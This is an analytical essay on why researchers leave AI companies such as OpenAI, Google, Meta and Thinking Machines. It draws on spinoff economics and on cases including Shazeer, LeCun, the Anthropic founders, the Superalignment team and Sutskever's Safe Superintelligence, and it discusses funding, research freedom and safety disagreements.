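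Investors now fund new AI companies very quickly. From January to early September 2026, at least nine AI companies reached a $1 billion valuation within six months of being founded, according to 虎嗅网's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026). Almost none had a product or revenue, so investors judged them by their founders' past work. Lin Junyang, who had led the Qwen models at the Chinese company Alibaba, left in March and registered a company in May. By August investors valued it at about $2 billion.

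Leonis Capital compared pricing a neolab to auctioning people who have left a large company. Globes' *בלי מוצר ובלי הכנסות* similarly describes a first investment of $100 million or $200 million as a way for many funds to secure a small team before OpenAI, Google or Meta can offer its members huge pay packages.

In Klepper and Thompson's terms, k has fallen sharply for a small number of well-known researchers. They may now leave over disagreements they would once have tolerated. For researchers who aren't known for a famous model, k may have changed much less.

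### From Thinking Machines Lab back to OpenAI

Money can also draw people back to the company they left. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab with several former colleagues. In July 2025 it raised about $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that three members of its founding team, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI six months later. At least one more researcher was reportedly following them. Another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had already gone to Meta.

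Murati told her staff that she had dismissed Zoph, while Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the company had been working to hire him for several weeks.

A former OpenAI researcher in contact with people at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". A neolab can give its founding team shares that might one day be worth billions, but it can't match the largest companies' cash offers. The heads of those companies were offering AI experts more than $300 million, according to a Wall Street Journal article reproduced by Low (2026). Google and Meta also let some researchers' shares vest within months. OpenAI and Anthropic had both talked about selling shares to the public within a year or two, which would let their employees cash in much sooner than neolab employees could expect to.

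Kahn and Goldman mention other possible reasons. Thinking Machines may not have had enough computing power for the research its staff wanted to do. It had released one product, a tool for adapting existing models. The former OpenAI researcher said that people had been frustrated about the direction of its products, although the company had since dealt with this. At OpenAI, Zoph would report to Simo rather than to the head of research, and Metz and Schoenholz would report to Zoph. The three may have wanted to work on products, as Metcalfe had at Xerox. If so, the size of the offer was only one of their reasons for leaving.

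These moves also differ from the pattern in the census data, where higher research spending had no measurable effect on moves to established companies. Babina and Howell's figures end in 2008 and cover all kinds of listed companies, few of which offered individual hires hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Departures that opportunity explains badly

The return to OpenAI is a good example of money influencing where researchers work, but it also shows how easily the theory can be made to fit any move. Whether someone leaves OpenAI for a start-up or goes back, we can say he took the better opportunity. To support the theory, someone has to measure the offers independently of people's choices and show that people took the better ones.

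The theory explains some departures better than others, even where we know roughly what the offers were. It explains the 2002 resignations from AT&T Labs poorly, because people left even though new positions were hard to find. Taylor quit PARC with no job to go to. The eight at Shockley Semiconductor had given up on Beckman before their investors appeared, so money affected how they left more than whether they wanted to leave.

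Resignations in which people give up unvested shares are harder to explain by money, law or opportunity, unless those people get something more valuable in return. An engineer who forfeits shares at Google to found a neolab may gain much more than they lose. The resignation of Jacob Coxon, who gave up his unvested Anthropic shares and used his departure to warn the public, is much harder to explain this way. It fits the theory if a clear conscience counts as an opportunity worth more than the shares. But every resignation would fit under that definition, so the theory could no longer be used to learn whether money or law mattered.

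The theory explains a little about who leaves. In Babina and Howell's study, founders had earned almost 50% more at their old employer than people who moved to established companies, although the two groups were similar in age, education and time at the company. Investors in AI likewise want people with impressive records. But every frontier AI company employs many such people, and most of them stay. Far more people could get a large offer than accept one, so those who leave probably differ in some other way, such as what they think of their employer's plans.

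Money also doesn't determine what kind of company people start. Investors gave billions of dollars to Safe Superintelligence, which says it will build a safe superintelligence and nothing else, but they also funded neolabs that want to automate scientific research or help people collaborate. Many neolabs are trying to build better AI models, the same goal as OpenAI and Google, so they don't fit the general pattern in the census data, where new companies are in fields remote from the parent company's business.

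Some founders of AI startups disagree with the large companies about how to build AI that matches human intelligence. Mint reports that many leading researchers think models like ChatGPT and Claude have hit a dead end and will never reach that level, which the companies that make them dispute. Researchers could have held that opinion for years without acting on it, but investors' money now lets some of them leave and test it. Their opinion still determines what they work on after they leave.

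## AI researchers who left over products and research freedom

AI researchers have repeated the opposite complaints of the PARC engineers and the Bell Labs physicists. Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped to build. Yann LeCun left Meta in 2025 after it tied his research group more closely to its products. Neither man said his employer was endangering the public, and Shazeer thought Google was too cautious.

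### Noam Shazeer and the chatbot Google would not release

Shazeer joined Google in 2000. In 2017 he and seven co-authors published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models (LLMs), which learn to write by predicting the next word. By about 2020 his colleague Daniel De Freitas had built a chatbot as a side project, and Shazeer helped him move it onto much bigger models. Google demonstrated it that year as Meena and later renamed it LaMDA, but did not let the public use it.

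Shazeer left Google in October 2021, according to MediaPost's *Character.AI Co-Founders Return To Google In Licensing Deal*, and he and De Freitas founded Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. When Sarah Wang, an investor, asked him why he had left, he said there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun" (*Universally Accessible Intelligence*, Shazeer and Wang, 2023). He put it more mildly in an interview that Business Insider (2023) reported, saying that a large company has to weigh what it might lose from a program that can say anything against what it might gain.

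Of the AI departures discussed here, Shazeer's is the closest to the Xerox view, in which employees leave because a big company will not develop their idea. But Xerox's managers understood Interpress, and Google's managers do not seem to have misjudged their technology either. Google had a reputation to protect, and a new company had almost none. Shazeer's choice of product suggests that he took the problem of false information seriously. He told Wang that an AI doctor would have to be extremely careful about it, whereas an AI friend is entertainment and may make things up.

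Shazeer also wanted a product to help pay for his research, unlike the Bell Labs physicists, who saw products as a distraction from research. He had concluded that the biggest improvements would come from scale, and that somebody would have to spend a billion dollars or more on a model instead of a million. To get that money, he said, you had to show a massively valuable application. He therefore described Character.AI as both a "product-first company" and one trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

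Shazeer wanted to "maximally accelerate" rather than wait five years for researchers to solve all the problems. Many of the people who later left AI companies over safety wanted their employers to be more careful about releases, so the caution that led Shazeer to leave Google might have helped an employer keep them.

In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring its founders back. About 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees went with them, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. Investors received $88 a share, roughly two and a half times the price in the last funding round. NDTV's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* (2026) says Shazeer reportedly made between $750 million and $1 billion. Character.AI continued to offer chatbots but stopped developing its own models, the research that the chatbots were supposed to fund, and switched to free models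 from other companies, such as Meta's.

Google paid billions partly to hire people it wanted for Gemini, its own family of models, and Shazeer became one of Gemini's leaders. It is therefore a little unfair to describe the deal only as Google paying for something it had once refused to release.

On 18 June 2026 Noam Shazeer announced that he was leaving Google again, this time for OpenAI. He called it a difficult decision and praised his colleagues, but gave no reason. Google told Reuters it was grateful for his contributions, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* (2026). His old complaint can hardly explain this move, since Google was already offering Gemini to hundreds of millions of people. He may have wanted a different role, or thought OpenAI's models had better prospects. OpenAI was also preparing for a possible stock market listing, though money probably mattered less to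 him after the 2024 deal.

### Yann LeCun at Bell Labs and Meta

LeCun had already seen a company turn research into products, and had enjoyed it. In an interview with Mitchell in *Machine Learning*, he recalled arriving at Bell Labs in October 1988 with code for a convolutional network, a program that looks for the same patterns at every position in an image. The group he joined gave him a big computer and about 7,000 handwritten digits from zip codes. Within two months his program recognized them better than any earlier program had. Bell's development groups then approached the researchers and said they had a use for it. By the mid-1990s the company was selling systems that read the amounts on cheques.

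He called this "kind of exciting", so he is an unlikely opponent of commercial research. The product groups came to him after the work had succeeded and, by his account, did not choose the problem. He was also lucky to work on something a bank would buy, which few of the physicists down the hall did.

Yann LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, in December 2013 to found its Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR), and for years he had considerable influence at the company. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, a report on a talk he gave in Paris, describes weekly debates among company leaders over whether to let anyone download and use Llama 2, one of Meta's language models. LeCun and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, argued strongly for it, and Mark Zuckerberg eventually agreed.

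That influence shrank in 2025. In April Meta released Llama 4, and LeCun later admitted in a Financial Times interview that its published test results were misleading, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Zuckerberg created TBD Lab to connect FAIR with the people who built Llama, and LeCun said in Paris that FAIR was pulled into the new group's short-term objectives. There was also talk of restricting what researchers could publish. The reorganization moved LeCun from reporting to Meta's chief product officer to reporting to Alexandr Wang, a much younger newcomer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy* (2025). Meta then cut 600 jobs in its AI division, including those of some senior FAIR directors.

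LeCun announced on 19 November that he would leave at the end of the year. He said he was starting a company to continue the "Advanced Machine Intelligence research program" he had pursued for several years at FAIR and New York University (SiliconANGLE, 2025). He named the company Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs.

The Bell Labs explanation fits his departure well. He left soon after the cuts and the reorganization and took up the same work elsewhere.

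LeCun also disagreed with Meta, and most of the industry, about strategy. He thinks LLMs are useful but offer no path to human-level intelligence. He wants to build "world models", which would learn how the physical world behaves, remember what they have learned and plan ahead. Yet Zuckerberg and Bosworth had supported his world-model research for years while another part of Meta built LLMs. The disagreement became much harder to tolerate once he had less say and his laboratory had less freedom. In Klepper and Thompson's model, a manager who loses influence may leave over an existing disagreement, even if her views haven't changed.

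Personal conflict probably mattered too. When the Financial Times asked him about Wang, LeCun said, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." Landymore, in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit*, thinks LeCun left mostly because of his relations with Zuckerberg and Wang. In Paris, however, LeCun said that he was not bitter and that he was still on good terms with Zuckerberg. Nearly all of this evidence comes from LeCun, who was promoting a company whose main premise is that Meta and its competitors are using the wrong technology.

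Meta's response was fairly friendly. Smith (2025) reported that Meta would not invest in AMI Labs but planned to work with it as a partner. None of LeCun's complaints were about safety. At the Paris talk, he said that blocking AI because you think it is dangerous would make you "a medieval obscurantist".

### OpenAI and the rationing of computing power

OpenAI began as a research laboratory and released its chatbot, ChatGPT, as a research preview in 2022. By early 2026 ChatGPT had 800 million users and investors valued the company at $500 billion. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a reprinted Financial Times report, drew on interviews with ten current and former employees. They said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT. In December 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive, declared a "code red" to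 improve ChatGPT after Google released a model that beat OpenAI's on independent tests.

Researchers at OpenAI apply to senior executives for computing "credits". According to people close to the company, those who did not work on language models often got none, or too few to find out whether an idea worked. The teams behind its image and video generators also felt neglected. One former senior employee said that people outside the main projects always felt like second-class citizens.

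A company can end a line of research by declining to fund it, without dismissing anyone or forbidding the work. When Lorrie Cranor's managers at AT&T Labs would not pay for her to attend a conference, she could pay her own way, but hardly any researcher could personally pay to train a large AI model.

Jerry Tworek left OpenAI in January after about seven years. He had helped build GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and he ran the team that worked on models that reason through a problem before answering. He wrote to colleagues that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He was interested in continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without forgetting what it already knew.

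People close to Tworek said OpenAI's leaders had refused him more staff and computing power, and that this ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. But people familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing kind of model was more promising. If so, the two researchers disagreed about which research would succeed, and the one with more authority prevailed. Kumar Patel left Bell Labs after losing a similar argument. Competition from Google may still have decided the matter indirectly, because a company in a close race has less computing power to spare for an idea its chief scientist doubts.

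Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the employees' account. He said long-term, foundational research still took up most of the company's computing and investment, with hundreds of projects that looked beyond any single product. Both accounts could be true, because a five-year effort to improve language models would count as long-term research for Chen but wouldn't help someone who wanted to study something else. Outsiders would need to see how OpenAI divides its computing among projects to judge his claim.

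The Financial Times grouped two other departures with Tworek's, though the reasons were different. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in 2025 and suggested that OpenAI was moving away from impartial research toward work that promoted the company, a problem that more computing power would not have solved.

Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT should behave, joined Anthropic in January. Two people familiar with her departure said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to the chatbot. That is closer to a safety complaint, but she did not comment publicly, so we don't know whether she would describe it that way.

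Investors may not mind that OpenAI put ChatGPT first or that researchers left. Jenny Xiao, a former OpenAI researcher who is now a partner at Leonis Capital, argued that the company's advantage has shifted from its research to its users' habits. If she is right, the focus on ChatGPT was a reasonable business decision, and OpenAI could lose many researchers before its customers noticed.

### Google DeepMind's change of leadership

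On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, the laboratory he co-founded in 2010 and sold to Google in 2014. He became DeepMind's chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. He reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive.

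Hassabis told staff that AGI was close and he wanted time to "focus on the big picture" (ETV Bharat, *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist*, 2026). He also planned to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. We can read this simply as a scientist handing administration to someone else. But Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google's next flagship model, had missed its planned June launch, and NDTV Profit reported that the leadership change raised questions about whether DeepMind would focus more on commercial work. Pichai told staff that Google had the talent, computing power and distribution to compete (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026).

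DeepMind had recently broken up the team behind AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) says the company reassigned some of the team and others left. This looks a lot like what happened at Bell Labs, but Alphabet has not abandoned the field, because Isomorphic Labs is using AI to look for new medicines. Jumper had joined Anthropic in June. Exame's *Nobel de Química deixa comando do DeepMind em reestruturação do Google* (2026) says the Financial Times revealed the break-up in July, but the order of these events does not show whether the break-up caused him to leave. He did not move to a university or a protein laboratory, where a scientist who left only to protect his subject might have gone.

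Jeff Dean's departure, announced the same day as Hassabis's new role, is better documented. Dean had worked at Google for 27 years and was its chief scientist. He left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found Discovery Loop, which aims to use AI to run much of the cycle of experiments that researchers now carry out. It is a public benefit corporation, which commits to a public purpose as well as to profit. Dean told the New York Times that outside a publicly traded company the team could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest.

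That is a wish for more freedom, but hardly a protest against Google. Pichai said he was excited to support Dean, and Alphabet is a founding investor and supplies the computing power. This makes Discovery Loop a licensed spin-off, like the later Xerox companies. The Xerox companies run by insiders tended to do worse, so the similarity is not entirely encouraging. Engadget thought the arrangement resembled circular financing, since Discovery Loop will spend some of Google's money on Google's cloud services. Alphabet has not said how large its stake is, so it is hard to tell how independent Dean will be.

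### Who pays for the freedom

Federico Capasso left Bell Labs for Harvard. LeCun was already a professor at New York University, so he could have left Meta and continued his research there. Instead he founded AMI Labs, which had raised $1.03 billion by March 2026 from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos's investment company (Oreskovic 2026). LeCun presumably thought that a university could not give him enough computers and staff to test his ideas.

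The investors valued AMI Labs at $3.5 billion before their money went in. If all of it bought new shares, they now own about 23% of the company and will lose money unless it ends up worth at least about $4.5 billion. They have no reason to want the company to publish papers that competitors can read for free. LeCun chose to be executive chairman instead of chief executive, partly to keep his freedom to do research. That role spares him the work of running the company, but the company still has to earn a return for its investors.

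Investors have been patient with neolabs so far, but researchers who leave to publish may still be disappointed. Singh reported that only slightly more than half of the neolabs The Economist counted had published any code, and that much of it was research demonstrations. A start-up with one valuable idea may have even more reason than Meta to keep it secret.

Philanthropy can fund less expensive research. Rishub Jain, a DeepMind researcher, wanted to study how people and AI could work together to check other AI systems. In a 2024 experiment, this approach did only modestly better than AI alone, and his colleagues lost interest. He continued in his spare time, paying for some of the computing himself, and left in May 2026 to co-found a nonprofit, Sampura Research. It has raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged, and Jain says he will have more resources for this work than he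 had at DeepMind. That much money would not go far toward the world models LeCun wants to build or the very large language models Shazeer had in mind when he left Google.

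## Safety-motivated departures that founded or joined AI companies

The founding of Anthropic looks much like the founding of Fairchild Semiconductor. OpenAI began as a research laboratory, took money from Microsoft and started to sell access to its models. Several people who had built those models then left together, found investors and turned Anthropic into one of OpenAI's main competitors. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's run-rate revenue, a yearly figure projected from recent sales, had reached $14 billion by February 2026. Anthropic went public that November, according to *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter about AI.

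In this account, safety is just the subject of the disagreement, as transistors were for Shockley and his staff. The founders' own explanations only partly fit this account, and they have changed over the years.

### How OpenAI became a business

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders wanted more money for computing power than donors were likely to give, so they created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn a return up to a limit, which was 100 times their investment for the earliest of them, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion later that year.

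Dario Amodei came to OpenAI from Google Brain and became its vice president of research. With colleagues including Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and Benjamin Mann, he developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that improved on earlier ones largely because they were bigger and learned from more text. In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 over the internet.

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other employees left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. That May they raised $124 million, about an eighth of what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. The boom in neolabs was still years away, so they are unlikely to have left for better funding.

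OpenAI finished converting to a for-profit company in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The new company is a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic has been from the start.

### The founders' changing explanations

The earliest accounts contain little criticism of OpenAI. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, a page of research notes, quotes a March 2022 interview in which Daniela Amodei said the group had wanted to make a focused bet on AI systems that people could steer, understand and rely on. The notes also quote a more pointed press report, in which two people familiar with the split said it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft investment.

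In a late 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Dario Amodei firmly denied that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they disliked the Microsoft deal or commercialization. He had helped to commercialize GPT-3 himself. He said they disagreed about how to reach very powerful AI in a way that was "cautious, straightforward, honest", and how to make safety more than something a company talks about because it helps with recruiting.

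But Amodei also said there had been a lot of discussion about exactly how to do the Microsoft deal. His denial therefore does not rule out that he accepted the investment but objected to its terms, or to what the company did with the money. The two anonymous sources had said only that the differences came after the investment, so both accounts may be true.

In another interview, he said he had left because he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, not because of technical disagreements, according to The Decoder. He had led the GPT-3 project, but people above him made the decisions about governance, safety studies and when to release models. NDTV quotes him as saying that OpenAI talked a lot about building AI the right way, but that he wasn't convinced it was serious. Business Today (2026) reported that in June 2026 he asked on Bloomberg why anyone would argue with people when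 "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them".

So the founders' explanation for leaving gradually shifted from research plans to dishonest leaders. The later versions may be more candid, since people who have just left often avoid attacking their old colleagues. They are also more useful to Anthropic. In *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, a Wall Street Journal investigation from March 2026, Hagey reported that Anthropic's internal brand strategy is to present itself as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and that Amodei had likened those rivals to tobacco companies. Anthropic's image benefits if the public thinks its founders left because they could not trust their leaders. In early 2022, Anthropic had much less reason to give that explanation because it had no chatbot on the market.

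### What the disagreement theory explains

Amodei's advice to people in his position resembles what managers do in Klepper and Thompson's model. He told Fridman that trying to argue with someone else's vision is "incredibly unproductive", and that it is better to leave with people you trust and run a "clean experiment" by doing things your own way.

The model also helps explain why Amodei left despite his influence at OpenAI. He said that he and Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, had probably been the people who set its research direction. In the model, a manager with that much influence usually stays. But Amodei apparently had much less say over governance and releases, which he came to care about. Klepper and Thompson give each manager a single weight for all decisions, whereas a real manager can have much more influence over research than over how it is used.

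The model's assumption that managers report their views honestly fits this case badly, because Amodei says he doubted that OpenAI's leaders meant what they said. If he was right, their insincerity would have made more discussion useless, which is a simpler explanation than the one in the model.

The managers in the model leave only to follow their own plan, but Amodei also wanted to change OpenAI. He describes a "race to the top," in which a company adopts careful practices and does well, and its competitors copy it to keep their customers and staff. He thinks this changes another company's behavior far more effectively than arguing with its leaders as their employee. His example was Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which commits the company to stricter precautions as its models gain more dangerous abilities. He said OpenAI and Google had adopted similar policies within a few months.

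Like Fairchild's founders, Anthropic's founders left their employer with technical knowledge that let them compete without first inventing a new product. The eight who left Shockley Semiconductor had learned how to make silicon transistors at that company's expense, and the group from OpenAI knew how to train a very large language model, which few people anywhere had done.

Anthropic also partly fits Thompson and Chen's description of people who leave to continue a plan that their employer is dropping. Amodei said that safety had, in a way, always been part of OpenAI's messaging, and that he wanted a company that would act on it. In Thompson and Chen's model, however, the founders and their former employer disagree about technology, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both went on building larger language models. It is also harder to tell which company stayed closer to the original aim than it was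 in Fairchild's case, because Fairchild's founders could point to a working transistor, and no product would prove that a company has been more careful.

### Ambition and personal mistrust

Hagey's investigation supports the less flattering view that the founders left because they had lost a struggle for power and recognition. But some of the quarrels it describes were about principle. People at OpenAI once debated whether to sell AGI to governments, or to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei found the idea completely unacceptable, but Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did not, according to a summary in The Decoder.

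Other quarrels were about status. Amodei tried to minimize Brockman's influence over GPT-2 and GPT-3. He repeatedly felt that OpenAI's leaders had passed him over, for instance when they left him out of a meeting with Barack Obama. In another scene from the investigation, relayed by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Sam Altman summoned the Amodeis to a meeting and accused them of scheming against him by getting colleagues to complain about him to the board. When another executive denied knowing anything about it, Altman denied having made the accusation, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

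Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, sued it over its change of structure, and Sutskever gave a deposition in the case on 1 October 2025. A lawyer asked him about a 2023 memo in which he had written that Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and had criticized Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Sutskever testified that he did not know the conditions precisely, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have refused outright. He was not a neutral witness, since he had described the dispute in the memo as Amodei against Brockman and himself.

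An executive might demand control of research because he was ambitious or because he believed his colleagues could not be trusted with a dangerous technology. The demand alone isn't enough to distinguish these motives, but Klepper and Thompson's theory suggests asking whether he would have stayed if the company had adopted his plan. Something close to a test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman and, that weekend, discussed a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI.

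Sutskever recalled a call with both Amodeis in which Anthropic's side expressed excitement about a merger with OpenAI and raised some practical obstacles. The talks ended almost at once. Drew pointed out in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that the deal could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI. If Sutskever remembered correctly, Anthropic's founders were at least willing to consider going back, provided they ran the company. Who ran OpenAI evidently mattered a great deal to them, but his account does not show what they wanted the power for.

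Others have supported Amodei's complaint about trust. In video testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026, Mira Murati said Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, Bloomberg Government reported. Sutskever, in his memo, accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Neither had joined the group that left for Anthropic, so they were somewhat independent of its founders. But both have since started companies that compete with OpenAI.

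Mistrust and safety may also overlap as explanations. If a company might build something that could harm many people, the honesty of whoever controls it is a safety question. This would explain why Amodei can give personal distrust as his reason and still present Anthropic as a company founded over safety. It does not explain why he minded about the Obama meeting, but people who leave for serious reasons can also have petty ones.

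Amodei replies that the motives don't matter much. He told Fridman that questions about which company is winning and who trusts whom are "profoundly uninteresting", and that he cares about whether the whole industry adopts better practices. That is reasonable as a point about consequences, since a founder's ambition or sincerity doesn't determine whether the company makes AI safer or makes it more dangerous by speeding up the competition.

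An argument he made in the same interview poses a harder problem for him, because it implies that founding a more careful competitor can't be enough on its own. He said that for some dangers it does not matter if three out of five companies are safe when the other two are not, and that nobody should trust companies to keep their voluntary promises. He therefore wanted regulation. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, he was still making the case for it in early December 2026, in an essay that set out five things AI legislation should include.

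### Superalignment and the 20% promise

The usual story, that researchers leave when a company turns to products, fits the 2024 departures from OpenAI much better than it fits the founding of Anthropic. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. It gave the team four years and publicly promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI then had. Less than a year later both leaders had resigned and the team no longer existed.

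About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise. They said its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models, even though the team's total use never came close to the promised 20%.

One person told Fortune that OpenAI had never made clear how it would count the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year for four years, as Quartz relayed. The first reading would give the team four times as much computing power as the second. A team that fell well short of 20% could still have received 5%, so the figures alone cannot establish how badly OpenAI broke its promise. The refused requests are stronger evidence, because they mean the researchers could not do work they wanted to do.

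OpenAI had pledged a share of the computing power it had in 2023, so even if it had kept the promise in full, that amount would have become a smaller part of its total as it bought more chips.

Leike had product experience from working on ChatGPT and GPT-4. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities before reaching a "breaking point", OODA Loop reported. Like the researchers at AT&T Labs and Jerry Tworek later at OpenAI, he wanted to continue work that his employer would not properly fund. But his departure was also partly a protest, because he thought OpenAI was neglecting a danger that its own models would create. AT&T, by contrast, could drop the research that the Bell Labs physicists were defending without endangering anyone.

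More chips might have kept him for a while, but he objected to the company's priorities in general. A company can grant one team's requests and still release its products faster than that team thinks is safe.

Leike's parting message was more hopeful than the advice of Amodei, who thinks it is a waste of time to argue with leaders whose vision you don't share. Leike had apparently argued with OpenAI's leaders for a long time before he gave up. When he left, he urged the company's employees to act with the "gravitas" their work called for and told them he believed they could still change its culture (Goldman, 2024).

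OpenAI merged what remained of Superalignment into its other research. Leike joined Anthropic, and Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists him as Head of Alignment there. By August 2024, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who had left OpenAI, including co-founder John Schulman. Being named in an article about safety researchers does not establish why each of them left.

Leike could resume much the same work at once because Anthropic already existed. Robert Taylor's researchers left PARC for Digital in a similar way in 1983, without having to raise money or find a building. In Klepper and Thompson's terms, Anthropic had lowered k, the cost of leaving, for anyone at OpenAI who shared its founders' worries. Later departures from OpenAI may therefore be weaker evidence about its conduct than they appear. An equally worried researcher in 2020 would have had to help found a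 company or leave the field's best-equipped laboratories, but by 2024 could apply for a job at Anthropic.

Leike's gains are harder to identify. He presumably expected Anthropic's leaders to take his subject more seriously than OpenAI's had. But his team there may not have received a larger share of computing power than his team at OpenAI, since Anthropic also needs its chips to train and sell models.

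### Ilya Sutskever and Safe Superintelligence

The reasons Sutskever has given under oath for resigning differ from Leike's, although the two resigned in the same week and people often describe their departures as one event.

Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. In 2023 the independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. Many of its screenshots came from Murati. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November. OpenAI's executives warned that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and the directors reinstated him within days.

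The eight who left Shockley Semiconductor had also complained to their boss's superior, Arnold Beckman, who agreed to act and then changed his mind. In both cases, the people who had complained were left working under the man they had tried to remove. The eight resigned within about two months of Beckman's reversal, and Sutskever left OpenAI six months after Altman's reinstatement.

The parts of the memo discussed at the deposition are mostly about honesty and management, but one part touched on safety. It accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion on OpenAI's deployment safety board, which reviewed new models before release. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether the board had reviewed the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo. He had believed what Murati told him, and he said he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge.

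Asked why he left OpenAI, Sutskever said he had "a big new vision" that felt more suitable for a new company. He described the purpose of his new company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), as "a new and different kind of research". He did not mention safety in either answer. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* attributes his break with Altman to ideology, saying that he wanted to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and to keep AI from being developed so fast that it endangered the public.

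Going by his testimony, Ilya Sutskever did not leave OpenAI over safety. His reasons sound more like those of Tworek or Yann LeCun, who left to pursue research their employers would not back. But he may have been cautious in his testimony, because a lawyer sat beside him, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI that had grown since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. The name he chose for his company, Safe Superintelligence, also suggests that safety may have been a motive.

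SSI's approach suggests a real technical disagreement. Amodei told Fridman that Sutskever convinced him, around 2016 or 2017, that AI models "just want to learn", an idea behind the strategy of making them ever larger. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) reports that Sutskever now says the age of scaling has given way to an age of research, in which progress depends on new ideas. OpenAI and Anthropic have built their businesses on scaling.

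Investors have given him far more money than the founders of Fairchild or Adobe received. Singh reported that SSI raised $1 billion within four months of its founding in June 2024, and investors later valued it at $32 billion. In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia announced an investment, which Singh puts at $5 billion, and agreed to supply computing power that Exame expects to increase SSI's training capacity tenfold. Before investing, Nvidia received what the announcement called "rare access" to SSI's secret research. Hardly anyone else outside SSI can judge whether its methods are new or safer.

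At that point SSI had operated for two years without selling a product or giving a public demonstration. Sutskever had not promised anything soon, but Globes reported in August that some investors were believed to be pressing him for progress toward a launch. It also reported that one of them, Gavin Baker, expected a first language model within days. The expected advance was in continual learning, the problem that had interested Tworek. In October, Singh described SSI's goal and funding but mentioned no model.

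## Safety-motivated departures to evaluators, nonprofits and public criticism

The founders of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence thought AI could be dangerous and went on building it. Other researchers with similar fears have moved to nonprofits that build no frontier models, or have resigned and criticized their old employers in public. Theories about founders explain this second group's departures poorly, because these researchers most wanted to change the company they had just left.

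### What a worried researcher gains by leaving

In Klepper and Thompson's model, a founder leaves her old firm so that she won't share its losses if it picks the wrong strategy. But someone who thinks her employer's AI may harm everybody can't escape that danger by resigning, because the company will be about as dangerous after she leaves, and possibly more so.

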